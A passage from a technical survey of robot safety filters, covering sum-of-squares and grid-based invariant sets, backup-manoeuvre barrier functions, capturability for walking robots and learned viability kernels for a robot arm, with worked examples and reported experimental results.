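On the boundary, ρ - V is zero, so this expression equals -dV/dt and proves that V isn't increasing. A semidefinite program can search for λ if V is fixed, or for V if λ is fixed, so the search usually alternates between the two. It can stop at a set that isn't the largest possible. The method can also miss valid sets because some polynomials are never negative but are not sums of squares.

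The amount of computation depends on the size of a matrix with one row for each product of variables up to a chosen degree. *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (Jaffar, 2026) reports measurements for three robot models. At the lowest degree tested, the matrix had 10 rows for a wheeled robot with three state variables and 91 for a quadrotor with twelve. One round of alternation took about 8 seconds for the wheeled robot and 4.6 minutes for the quadrotor. Most of that time was spent building the optimization problem, not solving it. Raising the degree of λ from 2 to 4 increased the quadrotor's matrix to 455 rows, and the calculation did not finish on the test computer.

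Madabushi and colleagues say that sum-of-squares methods are usually limited to systems with fewer than ten state variables. Jaffar's quadrotor exceeds this limit, but Jaffar computes funnels, which are sets around a planned path that contain the robot for a limited time under a fixed controller. The program looks for the smallest funnel, whereas the designer of a safety filter wants the largest set from which the robot can stay safe forever.

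Jaffar's certificates also apply only to polynomial approximations of the dynamics at selected times. For the wheeled robot, Jaffar checked 39,000 points on the boundary of each of three funnels against the original equations and found no violations. This is good evidence, but not proof, that the approximation was accurate enough.

### Replacing the grid with column heights

The cart's table for the deletion method needed only one number per speed, the smallest surviving distance, because if the cart can stay safe from some distance, it can also stay safe from any greater distance at the same speed. Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues (2026) turn this shortcut into a general method in *Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems*.

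It requires an ordering of the states from safer to less safe. For the cart, a state is at least as safe as another if its distance is no smaller and its speed no higher. The dynamics are monotone if, whenever two carts start in ordered states and take the same action, their next states are in the same order. In addition, every state at least as safe as an allowed state must be allowed.

Under these conditions, the surviving cells in each column of the grid form an unbroken block that starts at the safe end, so the program stores only the block's height. It updates the height by binary search, starting with the middle cell of the block. If some action from that cell keeps the robot in the current set for every disturbance, all the safer cells pass too, and the program next tests a less safe cell. If no action works, all the less safe cells fail too, and it tests a safer one. A column of 1,000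 cells needs about 10 tests.

With three state variables and 1,000 cells per axis, one round takes about 10⁷ tests instead of 10⁹. An older method for monotone systems stores only the least safe cells that remain, but it may have to compare each with all the others, up to about 10¹² comparisons. It also must update its list one cell at a time, while a graphics processor can search many columns at once because they are independent.

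Sonmez and colleagues tested the method on driving problems with a single high-end graphics card.

| Problem | State variables | Time for 10⁹ cells | Largest grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe gap behind another car | 3 | 17 ms | 10¹⁴ cells in 7.9 s |
| Left turn after an oncoming car | 3 | 26 ms | 10¹⁴ cells in 19 s |
| Left turn before an oncoming car | 3 | 42 ms | 10¹⁴ cells in 70 s |
| Keeping a safe gap, with delayed motor response | 5 | 143 ms | 10¹¹ cells in 4.9 s |

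On the three-variable problems with a billion cells, the method was about 7,000 to 8,200 times as fast as an improved version of the older one. Sonmez and colleagues prove that both methods return the same set, the largest robust controlled invariant set on the grid. Part of the speedup comes from the parallel hardware.

The method removes only one axis, so the number of columns still grows exponentially with the number of remaining axes. A grid of 10¹⁴ cells can have as few as three equal axes, with about 46,000 cells per axis and 2 billion columns. The arm with twelve state variables would still need 10²² columns at 100 cells per axis.

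This speed allows a robot to recompute the set while it moves. In a simulated left turn between two oncoming cars, the program recomputed a set with 10¹⁰ cells whenever it measured a large enough change in a car's speed. Each update took about 62 to 77 milliseconds, which fit within the 100 milliseconds between control actions. The controller combined one set for waiting until the first car had passed with another for turning before the second arrived. Sonmez and colleagues point out that there may be no single action that keeps the car in both sets, the same conflict that arose between the cart's wall and minimum-speed rules. The controller also penalised leaving the sets but did not forbid it, so the simulation carries no formal safety guarantee.

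Few robots are monotone, and even a mass on a spring is not. A higher velocity increases the position, so the ordering would have to treat high velocity and high position alike, as both safer or both less safe. But at a higher position the spring pulls back harder and reduces the velocity, so the ordering would also have to treat them as opposites. A robot joint that a controller holds at a set angle behaves much like a mass on a spring. In an arm, moving one joint also pushes on the others, in directions that depend on the arm's posture.

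The condition on the rules fails just as easily. A car that must stay between two lane markings is not always safer further left or further right. Adding a minimum speed to the cart's rules also breaks the condition, because slowing down helps the cart avoid the wall but can violate the speed rule.

### Dynamics learned by a neural network

A grid of boxes can also handle dynamics that include a neural network. In Ye, Zhang and Xu (2026), *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems*, the network is part of the model that predicts the next state, where it can correct a simpler set of equations or replace them. The method searches for safe actions itself instead of using the network as a controller.

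For each box of states, the program calculates a second box that is certain to contain the next state. The edges of this second box depend linearly on the action, and whether the box fits inside the candidate set can change only when one of these edges crosses an edge of the set. The crossings divide the possible actions into finitely many regions. The program has to test only one action per region, because all actions in a region give the same result.

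If no action works for a box, the program splits it in two and tests each half. It discards pieces that still fail at a minimum width. It repeats this until a round removes nothing, and the remaining boxes then form a controlled invariant set. A separate calculation finds boxes from which every action leads out of the constraint set or into a box already known to lie outside the kernel. Some boxes remain undecided, so the result is a pair of sets, one contained in the kernel and one containing it.

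Both calculations always finish for a given minimum box width. Ye and colleagues tested the method on two problems with two state variables each, and the undecided region shrank as the boxes became smaller. For a car keeping to its lane, the method found the invariant set in 0.2 to 3.8 seconds. For a vehicle in a turbulent flow, it took 80 seconds with a minimum width of 1/1,024 of each axis and 34 minutes with 1/4,096.

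The set is invariant only for the neural network's predictions, and Ye and colleagues leave the extension to uncertain dynamics to future work.

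## Stopping and backup manoeuvres as proof that a safe action exists

A designer doesn't have to compute an invariant set if the robot has a manoeuvre that ends somewhere safe. The automatic system that rescued the F-16 pilot in 2016 used one when it rolled the wings level and pulled up. Before each action, a filter can simulate the action followed by such a manoeuvre. If the simulated motion breaks no rule and ends in a small set that the designer has already certified, the robot can safely take the action. The states that pass this kind of test form a controlled invariant set, even though nobody has written it down.

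### Why the test works

Let the base set B be a small invariant set inside the constraint set K, and let π be a backup policy that keeps the robot in B once it is there. For the cart, B can be the resting states in front of the wall, and π can brake until the cart is at rest. Let R_N be the set of states from which, under π, the robot stays in K for N steps and is in B at step N.

R_N is controlled invariant because, at any state x in R_N, the action π(x) keeps the robot in R_N. This action takes the robot to a state x′, from which π continues along the same path, so the robot stays in K and reaches B after N-1 more steps. Since π keeps the robot in B, it is still there one step later, N steps after x′. Therefore x′ is also in R_N. This is the shift-and-append proof of recursive feasibility, with the backup policy in place of the optimiser's plan. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen,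 Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) gives the continuous-time version, which Gurriet and others published in 2018.

The proof uses no property of π outside B, so π can be an unverified neural network. If π steers badly from some state, the simulation from that state fails and the state is not in R_N. A bad backup policy makes R_N smaller, but the guarantee still holds for the states in it.

If the state after the proposed action is in R_N, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it follows the backup policy. This filter only needs to run a simulation, whereas the predictive safety filters that Schoellig and colleagues describe search for a backup trajectory by optimisation, which can fail to converge. But because the filter checks only the trajectory that its backup policy produces, it can reject an action even when a different escape would have kept the robot safe.

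### How much of the kernel a backup recovers

The table shows how the backup policy and the time allowed affect the distance the continuous cart needs. The cart's brakes can slow it at no more than 2 m/s².

| Backup policy | Time allowed | Distance needed at 2 m/s | Distance needed at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 2 s | 1 m | 4 m |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 1 s | 1 m | not recoverable |
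| Brake at 1 m/s² | 4 s | 2 m | 8 m |
| Brake at 1 m/s² | 2 s | 2 m | not recoverable |

Full braking recovers the whole viability kernel if the cart is allowed two seconds to stop. With only one second, the cart can't stop from more than 2 m/s, so the filter never lets it go faster. Allowing more time can enlarge the set but never shrink it, because a robot that has reached B stays there.

Chen, Jankovic and colleagues compared such a set with the kernel for a car that had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane and within 60 degrees of the lane's direction. They approximated the kernel using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A backup that steered back to the centre at a fixed speed gave a set smaller than the kernel but larger than the one obtained with a sum-of-squares polynomial of degree 4. When the backup steered more aggressively and slowed to a stop, its set became almost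 identical to the kernel.

### The cost moves to run time

If a robot arm with twelve state variables takes two seconds to stop, a simulation with one-millisecond steps evaluates the dynamics 2,000 times for each proposed action. The grid for the same arm had 10²⁴ cells. But the simulation must run again at every control step, while a filter with a precomputed set only looks up the answer.

In the comparison by Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, the Hamilton-Jacobi method needed 37.3 seconds of advance computation for the car and then half a millisecond per action. The backup method needed no advance computation but took 5 milliseconds per action. It also worked for a quadrotor model with 16 state variables, which is too many for a grid, and took about 33 milliseconds per action.

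Solving a quadratic program took most of that time. The filter needs the program because it adjusts the proposed action instead of only accepting or rejecting it. Its control barrier function is the smallest margin along the simulated backup trajectory, including the margin by which the trajectory ends inside B. The Hamilton-Jacobi value function is the same kind of margin for the best possible policy. The filter imposes the barrier condition at many moments along the trajectory, so the program has many constraints.

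For the cart, suppose a simulated stop at full braking strength b leaves a distance D(τ) to the wall after τ seconds. If the cart's acceleration now is a instead of -b, the predicted distance at that future moment changes at the rate -τ(a + b). The barrier condition is therefore

τ(a + b) ≤ γD(τ) for every τ until the cart stops.

If the cart is 2 metres from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and brakes with b = 2, it stops after one second with 1 metre left. With γ = 1, the condition at τ = 1 is the strictest and requires a ≤ -1, the same limit as the stopping-distance barrier function gave earlier.

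Unlike the condition for the present distance to the wall, this condition depends on the action, because braking now changes where the cart will be later. The program also has a solution at every recoverable state, because if the robot follows the backup policy, the predicted margins at fixed future moments don't change, and their zero rate of change satisfies the condition. The designer only has to choose B and its gain so that the backup also satisfies the condition at the end of the trajectory.

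A computer can check the trajectory at only finitely many moments, and the robot could break a rule between two of them. *SafeSpace* (2026) points out that the states passing the sampled check form a larger set than the true safe set, and assumes that keeping the robot in the larger set is good enough. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues note that a designer can use the rate at which trajectories diverge to bound the error, which makes it possible to add a margin.

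*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a filter of this kind for the VISTA F-16 jet. The filter blends the commands of a human or AI pilot with those of a backup controller. Far inside the implicit set, the pilot's commands pass through, and at the boundary the backup controller takes over completely.

### When to switch to the backup

A filter that judges every action by whether an immediate retreat would be safe can reject safe actions. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot in a narrow corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly swept through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy was to drive to a pocket in the side wall and wait there.

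They compared the backup barrier function with two filters that switch between policies. Model predictive shielding simulates the task policy for one control interval and then the backup policy. Gatekeeper tests many switching times, up to 10 seconds ahead in this comparison, and lets the task policy continue if any of them gives a safe trajectory that ends in the base set. One of these times is a single control interval, so Gatekeeper accepts every state that model predictive shielding accepts. Gatekeeper stays safe because it stores the safe trajectory it found and can always follow it.

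With the barrier function or model predictive shielding, the robot kept retreating to the pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket for the first pass, left once it had a safe trajectory, and reached the goal. The task policy stayed in control for 87.5% of the steps with gatekeeper, 55.3% with model predictive shielding and 28.8% with the barrier function, averaged over only five trials. Gatekeeper intervened less because it also checks later switching times, and a robot that can't safely switch to its backup manoeuvre now may be able to do so after carrying on for a few seconds. This longer search took about 11 milliseconds per decision, or 1.3 milliseconds when the computer tried the switching times in parallel.

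### Learning the backup policy

Engineers usually design backup policies by hand, which can leave much of the kernel unused. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) instead train a neural network as the backup policy, which brings the robot to a certified base set. A projection layer corrects the actions of a separate task policy.

The base set is an ellipsoid around an equilibrium. Yun and colleagues approximate the dynamics near that point by linear equations, compute a linear controller, and make the ellipsoid small enough that the controller stays within the actuator limits and the robot stays within the safety limits. They have to certify only this set. In their first test, a vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane, and the base set contains states in which it drives along the lane at about 5 m/s, at most 21 centimetres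 off centre. In the second, a quadrotor must stay below a ceiling at 3 metres, and the base set surrounds a hover at 2 metres.

The recovery policy learns by trial and error in simulation. It receives a reward of βⁿ, where β is slightly below 1, if it reaches the base set in n steps without breaking a rule, and 0 otherwise. With the vehicle's β of 0.92, the reward is 0.43 for a recovery in 10 steps and 0.19 for one in 20, so the policy learns to recover quickly as well as safely. Quick recovery matters because the simulated backup has a fixed time limit. Like any backup policy, the network needs no certificate outside the base set.

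The projection layer takes the task policy's output and finds the closest action that satisfies the backup barrier conditions. It solves the usual quadratic program, but in a form that lets the training algorithm calculate how a change in the network's output changes the corrected action, so the task policy can learn with the layer in place. The safety theorem holds for any task policy, even an untrained one, if the robot starts in the recoverable set.

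Yun and colleagues made both tasks conflict with the rules. The vehicle had to follow a path that swung 2.5 metres to each side, well outside the lane. The quadrotor, a model with ten state variables, had to fly a vertical loop with a full flip, and the top of the loop was half a metre above the ceiling. They trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy in 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
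|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection layer, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |
| Projection layer, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Filter with an explicit barrier function | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| No filter, large penalty for violations | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| No filter, small penalty for violations | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |

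The path swings outside the lane, so a vehicle that obeys the rules can't follow it exactly. Even a vehicle that followed the path perfectly inside the lane and otherwise stayed at the lane's edge would have a root-mean-square error of about 0.35 metres over a full swing. The vehicle came much closer to this figure with the learned backup than with the hand-designed one, but it kept its target speed less accurately because the reward gave more weight to sideways position. Yun and colleagues suspect that the violations under model predictive shielding came from rapid switching near the lane's edge.

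The learned policy helped because it could recover from more states. Within one second, it recovered the vehicle from 33% of a box of test states, compared with 23% for the hand-designed controller. The box includes doomed states, so no policy could reach 100%. In a separate study, Yun and colleagues trained a new recovery policy with three seconds allowed and compared the set of states it could recover from with a Hamilton-Jacobi computation of the kernel. On the slice of states with a speed of 5 m/s, that set covered 98.18% of the kernel's grid points. This result covers only one slice of a model with three state variables and does not apply to the policy in the tracking test.

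The kernel could not be computed for the quadrotor, so states were sampled near those that the manoeuvre passes through. The share from which the quadrotor could recover rose from 60% to 84%, and close to the ceiling it rose from 35.5% to 69.3%. The filter with an explicit barrier function did badly here because its high-order barrier function constrained only the thrust, so it could not use the quadrotor's rotation to escape. The simulated backup, in contrast, shows the effect of every input on the later height.

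An ablation on the quadrotor shows that the projection layer provides the safety. When Yun and colleagues trained a policy with the layer and then switched the layer off, the quadrotor crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by an average of 49 centimetres at the worst point. The policy had learned to perform well with the layer's corrections, but not to be safe without them. Adding the layer to a policy trained without it made every episode safe, but training with the layer cut the tracking errors by a further 41 to 45%.

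On one graphics card, the recovery policy took 14 minutes to train for the vehicle and 40 minutes for the quadrotor. The task policy took 4 hours for the vehicle and 13 hours for the quadrotor. Choosing an action took 0.34 milliseconds for the vehicle, which has 50 milliseconds between control steps, and 0.62 milliseconds for the quadrotor, which has 20. Adding two walls to the quadrotor's task nearly tripled the number of constraints in the program but raised the time per action only to 0.82 milliseconds, and every episode was still safe.

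The guarantee requires a known, deterministic model, and all the tests were simulations with an exact model. The 100% figures cover only episodes that began in recoverable states, as the theorem requires. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, rules that depend on camera images, and tests on hardware to future work. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses part of this problem by putting a running estimate of unknown model parameters into the backup conditions.

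### Braking, and when a stopped robot is still unsafe

Braking is the simplest backup for most robot arms and road vehicles, because a machine at rest can usually stay at rest. An arm joint turning at 2 radians per second that can decelerate at 10 radians per second squared needs 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, to stop. The filter has to simulate all the joints together and check the whole arm for collisions during the stop, since a link can hit something even if every joint stops within its own range. The available deceleration also depends on posture and load, because a motor lowering a heavy object has to support its weight as well as stop it. The safe-abort procedure for an arm in the next section uses this kind of stop.

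A car that follows another can rely on the car ahead needing some distance to stop. Suppose both travel at 20 m/s, the follower brakes at 5 m/s² and the leader can't brake harder than 8 m/s². The follower needs 40 metres to stop and the leader at least 25, so a gap of 15 metres is enough if they brake at the same moment. If the follower reacts half a second late, the gap must be 25 metres. This base set depends on the assumed limit on the leader's braking, so it fails if the leader hits something and stops at once.

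The simulation must last long enough for the robot to stop. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) states this condition for a filter that samples many action sequences, each ending in a standstill or another invariant state. If at least one sampled sequence is safe after the proposed action, the robot takes the action and the filter stores the sequence. Otherwise, the robot carries out the next action of the previously stored sequence. Provided the filter found a safe sequence at the start, failing to sample one later can therefore cause an unnecessary intervention but not a safety violation.

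Stopping proves that a robot is safe only if the robot can stay stopped without breaking a rule. In the corridor that Kim, Menon and colleagues simulated, the obstacle would hit a robot that stopped anywhere but the pocket or the goal. A car that stops on a level crossing has the same problem. A hovering drone is safe only until its battery runs low, and a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air. For such machines, the designer needs a base set in which the robot keeps moving, such as a circling flight path or the steady lane-keeping that Yun and colleagues used.

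### Walking robots

A walking robot can't freeze in mid-step, because its body would topple past the foot it is standing on. Engineers often describe this with the linear inverted pendulum, a model in which the body is a point mass at constant height z above the ground, on a massless leg. If the body is at x and the foot at p, the body accelerates at

ω²(x - p), with ω = √(g/z),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The body speeds up as it moves away from the foot.

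Let V be the body's velocity and c = x + V/ω. This point moves at the rate ω(c - p), so it moves away from the foot exponentially unless the foot is exactly at c. If the foot is there, the body slows to rest above it. Researchers therefore call c the capture point. A state is N-step capturable if the robot can stop by taking at most N more steps. It is 0-step capturable if the robot's feet already cover a capture point.

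For a robot with point feet that walks forwards, the model reduces to a single number, the distance r by which the capture point is ahead of the foot when the foot lands. If the next step takes a time T and has length L, the distance after it is

r e^(ωT) - L.

To stop after one step, the robot has to bring this to zero. With a longest step L and a shortest step time T, it can do so if r is at most L e^(-ωT). Each further step adds a smaller term, so the limit for N steps is

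L(e^(-ωT) + e^(-2ωT) + ... + e^(-NωT)).

Yeganegi, Khadiv and colleagues (2020), in *Robust walking based on MPC with viability guarantees*, simulate a humanoid whose pendulum is 0.8 metres high and whose longest step is 0.6 metres. If each step takes half a second, and we ignore the length of the feet, the limits are these:

| Steps allowed | Largest distance r |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 cm |
| 2 | 12.2 cm |
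| 3 | 12.5 cm |
| no limit | 12.6 cm |

The final value is L/(e^(ωT) - 1). Khadiv, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Walking Control Based on Step Timing Adaptation*, prove that it is also the limit of viability in this model. If r is above this limit, even the longest and quickest step multiplies the excess by e^(ωT), about 5.8 here, so the robot falls after a few steps. If r is at or below the limit, such a step keeps it there.

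Every capturable state is viable as long as the robot can stand still safely, but some viable states are not capturable. At exactly 12.6 centimetres, the pendulum robot can walk forever at full stride but can never stop. Yeganegi and colleagues describe this as the difference between a closed set and an open one. The two sets differ more in other models. The hopping robot that Heim and Spröwitz studied never loses energy, so it can hop on the spot forever but can't come to rest in any number of hops.

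The recoverable sets earlier in this section required one fixed policy to reach the base set. Capturability lets the robot choose any steps that bring it to a standstill. For the pendulum, two steps cover 97% of the viable range of r. Quicker steps help far more than additional ones. Taking a step in 0.4 seconds instead of 0.5 would raise the limit from 12.6 to 19.6 centimetres.

Khadiv and colleagues built a walking controller on this result. Most controllers avoid falls by planning several steps ahead with fixed step times, because choosing both times and places over several steps makes the problem nonconvex. Khadiv and colleagues prove that planning one step is enough if the robot can choose both when and where to step and the planned step keeps r within the viable limit. The equation for a single step is linear in e^(ωT), so the controller can solve for that quantity instead of T, which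 keeps the problem a small quadratic program. In simulation, the controller kept a full humanoid with unpowered ankles walking through pushes and foot slips. But the guarantee that every viable state stays viable applies to the pendulum, not the humanoid.

A push can move the measured state outside the pendulum's viability kernel, and a planner that starts from there produces a motion that diverges. Yeganegi and colleagues instead give the planner the nearest state inside the kernel, and they account for how far the swinging foot can still travel before it lands. The planner always has a motion that doesn't diverge. A second controller, which uses a model of the whole body, tries to make the robot follow that motion.

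Correcting the state in the planner doesn't move the robot, and in the pendulum model a robot outside the kernel is certain to fall, so the method relies on the real robot having options that the pendulum lacks, such as swinging its arms or changing the height of its body. In one test by Yeganegi and colleagues on the pendulum alone, the ordinary planner diverged after a sideways disturbance while the corrected one recovered, but they had reset the simulated state to the corrected value. The test assumes that the second controller succeeds, and shows that the planner works in that case. In the full-body simulation, which is better evidence, a 41-kilogram humanoid stayed upright through four sideways pushes of 35 to 70 newtons, each lasting a fifth of a second. But the pendulum's kernel is not an inner approximation of the humanoid's, because the model also leaves out limits that the humanoid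 has.

Four-legged robots need a different base set, because some of their gaits never pass through a balanced standstill. A robot that paces on the spot lifts both legs on one side at once, so it is always tipping one way or the other. *Quadruped Capturability and Push Recovery via a Switched-Systems Characterization of Dynamic Balance* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) replaces standing still with a controlled invariant set of "dynamically balanced" states for each gait. The method works backwards from this set, using polytopes and the pendulum model, to compute in advance the states from which the robot can return to it. After a push, the robot uses the result to choose its next footsteps. On a replica of the Mini Cheetah, a small quadruped, the method improved recovery from disturbances by up to 100% over a leading existing controller. The pendulum model ignores the impact of each foot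 on the ground. The experiments support this simplification in practice, but the guarantee still applies only to the model.

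## Learned approximations and the errors they make

A filter that simulates a backup manoeuvre has to repeat the simulation at every control step. A neural network can instead learn the viability kernel in advance. Checking a state then takes a single quick calculation, even for robots with too many state variables for a grid. But the network will almost certainly misclassify some states, and the designer usually doesn't know which.

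### Three ways to train the network

A network for the cart would only have to learn the distances 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 for the five speeds. No such list exists for a robot arm, so the training examples have to come from another source.

Training examples can come from the edge of the kernel. Lunardi and colleagues use Viability-Boundary Optimal Control (VBOC), which picks a random posture of the arm and a random direction of motion. An optimiser then finds the highest speed in that direction from which the arm can still come to rest without breaking a limit. For the cart at 4 metres from the wall, that speed would be 4 m/s. The network learns to predict the top speed from the posture and direction. Every example lies on the boundary, so no computation is spent on states that are obviously safe or obviously bound to break a limit. The method applies only to fully actuated machines, such as arms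 with a motor at every joint.

Networks can also learn the Hamilton-Jacobi value J, the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible. Derajić solves the reachability equation on grids for many small scenes and trains a network to reproduce the solutions. For robots with too many variables for a grid, a search over sequences of extreme control inputs approximates the values. The training also penalises the network wherever its output violates the equation. This version produced candidate barrier functions for systems with up to 13 state variables.

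The third approach is reinforcement learning, in which the program improves its estimate of J from experience, real or simulated. The rule J(x) = min(m(x), max J(next state)), where m is the present margin, is not enough to determine J. Any constant below every margin also satisfies it. Programs therefore use a discounted version with a factor γ slightly below 1:

J(x) = (1 - γ) m(x) + γ min(m(x), max J(next state)).

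This equation has only one solution, but it is not exactly the value we want. At d = 15 and v = 4, the cart is a quarter of a metre too close to stop. Under full braking its distances are 15, 8, 3, 0 and finally -1, if the model lets it roll past the wall. The discounted value is a weighted average of these distances, with more weight on earlier ones. With γ = 0.9 it is +1.8, so even a perfectly trained network would classify this doomed state as viable. Moving γ closer to 1 shrinks the error, and designers also make the filter intervene at a threshold above zero.

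### Dangerous errors, restrictive errors and average accuracy

A network makes a dangerous error when it classifies a doomed state as viable, because the filter may then let the robot enter that state. The opposite error is restrictive. If the network classifies a viable state as doomed, the filter blocks safe actions, and the robot may be slow or fail to finish its task. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), an overly restrictive camera-based filter kept a robot arm from spilling the contents of a bag, but also stopped it from lifting the bag.

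The designer can usually trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, and can also rule out some dangerous errors by construction. J is never greater than the present margin, so Derajić computes that margin directly and has the network learn only a non-negative amount to subtract. However badly the network is trained, the predicted safe set then never overlaps an obstacle that the robot has detected. For the cart, the margin is d and the correct amount to subtract is v². If the network subtracts too little, the predicted safe set can still include the doomed state d = 12 at top speed, but it can't include a state beyond the wall.

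High average accuracy doesn't make a learned set invariant. Suppose a network correctly classifies all of the cart's 505 states with d from 0 to 100 except (15, 4), which it classifies as viable. Its accuracy is 99.8%. A cart that coasts at top speed from d = 47 passes through 39, 31 and 23, and the filter then lets it coast to 15. Even braking from there leads to (8, 3), which the network correctly classifies as not viable, so the filter has no permitted action left and the cart is certain to crash.

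A single restrictive error can also leave the filter stuck, as the one-second rule did earlier. If the network's only mistake is to classify (9, 3) as doomed, the filter rejects every action at (16, 4), even though the network is again 99.8% accurate and makes no dangerous errors.

Average accuracy also weights all states equally, although a robot visits some more often than others. A policy that pushes towards a limit keeps bringing the robot back to the boundary, where the network is most likely to be wrong.

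### A learned set for a robot arm

Lunardi and colleagues give unusually detailed evidence about these errors. They learned sets for the Unitree Z1, a six-joint arm, and used them in the MPC schemes described earlier, which constrain different steps of the plan to lie in the set.

They approximated the set of states from which the arm can come to rest within 45 control steps, rather than the whole kernel. This set is controlled invariant, and its fixed time limit keeps the stopping calculation short. They sampled random postures, discarded those in collision, and solved one VBOC problem for each of the rest. Most of the resulting top speeds were high, and the network was less accurate at low ones, so they duplicated examples until all speeds were about equally common.

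For four moving joints, which means eight state variables, VBOC generated 600,000 boundary states in about 10 hours on a 32-core machine. For five joints and a different set of obstacles, it took about 72 hours to generate 1.2 million states. Learning makes larger systems manageable, but the computation VBOC needs still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

The controller multiplies the network's predicted top speed by 1 - α, where α is a safety margin. With α = 30%, a state counts as safe only if the arm moves at no more than 70% of the predicted top speed. The controller then correctly rejects some unsafe states it would otherwise have accepted, but it also rejects more safe ones.

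In the main test, the four-joint arm had to bring its tip to a target close to a ball and the ground. Each controller attempted the task from the same 400 random postures, for 800 steps of 5 milliseconds. A run failed if a joint hit its limit or the tip hit an obstacle. Performance was measured by comparing each controller's cost, which combines distance from the target and control effort, with that of a plan optimised over the whole task. This comparison excluded any task that at least one controller failed.

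The controller without a terminal set failed almost 70% of the tasks when its horizon was 15 steps. The controller that required every plan to end at rest never failed, but its cost rose steeply as the horizon got shorter. The controllers with the learned set were much less sensitive to the horizon. With horizons of 30 steps or fewer, the hard terminal, receding and parallel schemes all failed less often than a soft terminal constraint. Their costs were also slightly lower than those of the controller without a terminal set, which often overshot the target.

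With the horizon fixed at 45 steps, increasing the margin α reduced failures for the three schemes. The receding-constraint scheme failed less than 2% of the time once α exceeded 30%. Compared with the optimised plan, the extra cost of the controllers that used the learned set rose only from about 15% to about 18%, while the extra cost of plans that had to end at rest was always over 30%.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the controller places the constraint. Only the three schemes could abort a task safely, and only they checked each new plan and fell back on the previous one if the check failed. The soft-constraint controller lacked these protections and was also the slowest. Its 99th-percentile computing time was 7.76 milliseconds, longer than one control step, compared with 4.78 milliseconds for the receding-constraint scheme. The results support the complete schemes,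 but some of the improvement may come from the fallbacks.

### Testing 100,000 states for invariance

Lunardi and colleagues also tested the learned sets directly. They sampled 100,000 states near the boundary of each set and used a solver to search for actions that satisfied each invariance condition. The table shows how often the search failed.

| Condition | Four joints | Five joints |
|---|---|---|
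| Controlled invariant | 0.91% | 0.72% |
| Up-to-N-step | 0.69% | 0.56% |
| Within-N-step | 0.62% | 0.52% |
| Back-and-forth-N-step | 0.031% | 0.079% |
| Back-and-forth-within-N-step | 0.02% | 0.071% |

For the four-joint set, about 910 of the sampled states failed the ordinary condition and about 20 failed the weakest one. This supports the idea that an approximate set comes closer to satisfying the multi-step conditions than to being controlled invariant. But the theorems about those conditions require every state in the set to pass, so they don't apply to either set.

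The percentages apply to the sampled states and are not failure rates for the robot. The samples came from near the boundary, where violations are most likely, so the rate over the whole set should be lower. A solver can also miss a solution that exists, in which case the test counts a good state as bad. But a controller that keeps operating near the boundary could meet bad states at a higher rate than the table shows.

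### Aborting safely when the set is wrong

Because the learned sets satisfied none of the conditions exactly, the controllers needed a way to stop the arm when planning failed. Lunardi and colleagues used safe abort, the stopping fallback described earlier. It requires only that the arm can come to rest, here within 45 steps, from every state in the learned set. It therefore still works when the set has restrictive errors, but a single dangerous error can make it fail.

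If planning keeps failing, the arm follows its last plan into the set, then follows a stopping trajectory that the controller computed in the meantime. Once the arm is at rest, the controller tries to plan again, and in some runs the arm then finished its task.

The stopping calculation no longer needs a second processor, because the controller can pause normal planning for one 5-millisecond control step and compute the stop instead. It performs only one iteration of the optimisation, which took 1.71 milliseconds on average and less than one control step in 422 of 423 cases.

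The procedure is proven to keep the arm within its limits, but the simulated arm sometimes broke them. The proof assumes that the learned set contains no dangerous errors and that the solver always finds a stopping trajectory in time. The implementation also ran only one solver iteration for each normal plan, so a plan could end slightly outside the set. The controller didn't check for this because strict checking had caused many unnecessary aborts.

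### Model errors and the hardware run

All of these simulations used an exact model of the arm. To test the effect of model errors, Lunardi and colleagues randomly changed the masses and other inertial properties of the simulated five-joint arm, which had to reach through a window-shaped obstacle. They ran 100 simulations at each level of error. Retraining the network with extra margins would have taken days, so they instead widened the simulated joint limits by 0.4% of their range and shrank the simulated obstacles by 1.5 millimetres.

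Failures became more common as the errors grew. The controller without a terminal set did worst. Apart from the controller whose plans always ended at rest, the receding and parallel schemes were the most robust. Wider margins reduced failures for the safe schemes. The margins were chosen by hand rather than derived from a bound on the model error, so the results show a trend but not how much margin a real arm needs.

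On the real Z1, the receding-constraint controller made the arm follow 15 centimetres from a box held by a person, who tried to lead the arm into obstacles. The network had learned a set for only five of the six moving joints, so wherever the plan had to lie in that set, the controller also required the sixth joint to be at rest in a fixed position. The recorded margins to the joint limits and obstacles stayed positive throughout.

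The MPC ran without state feedback. Because the arm's joints have so much friction, the MPC started each plan from its own previous prediction instead of the measured state, and the arm's built-in controller followed the predicted positions. The run shows that the planning works on real hardware at nearly the required speed, with 8% of the control cycles taking longer than the planned 10 milliseconds. It doesn't show that the planner can correct for differences between the model and the arm, because information about those differences never reached the planner.

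### A filter for walking robots in unfamiliar places

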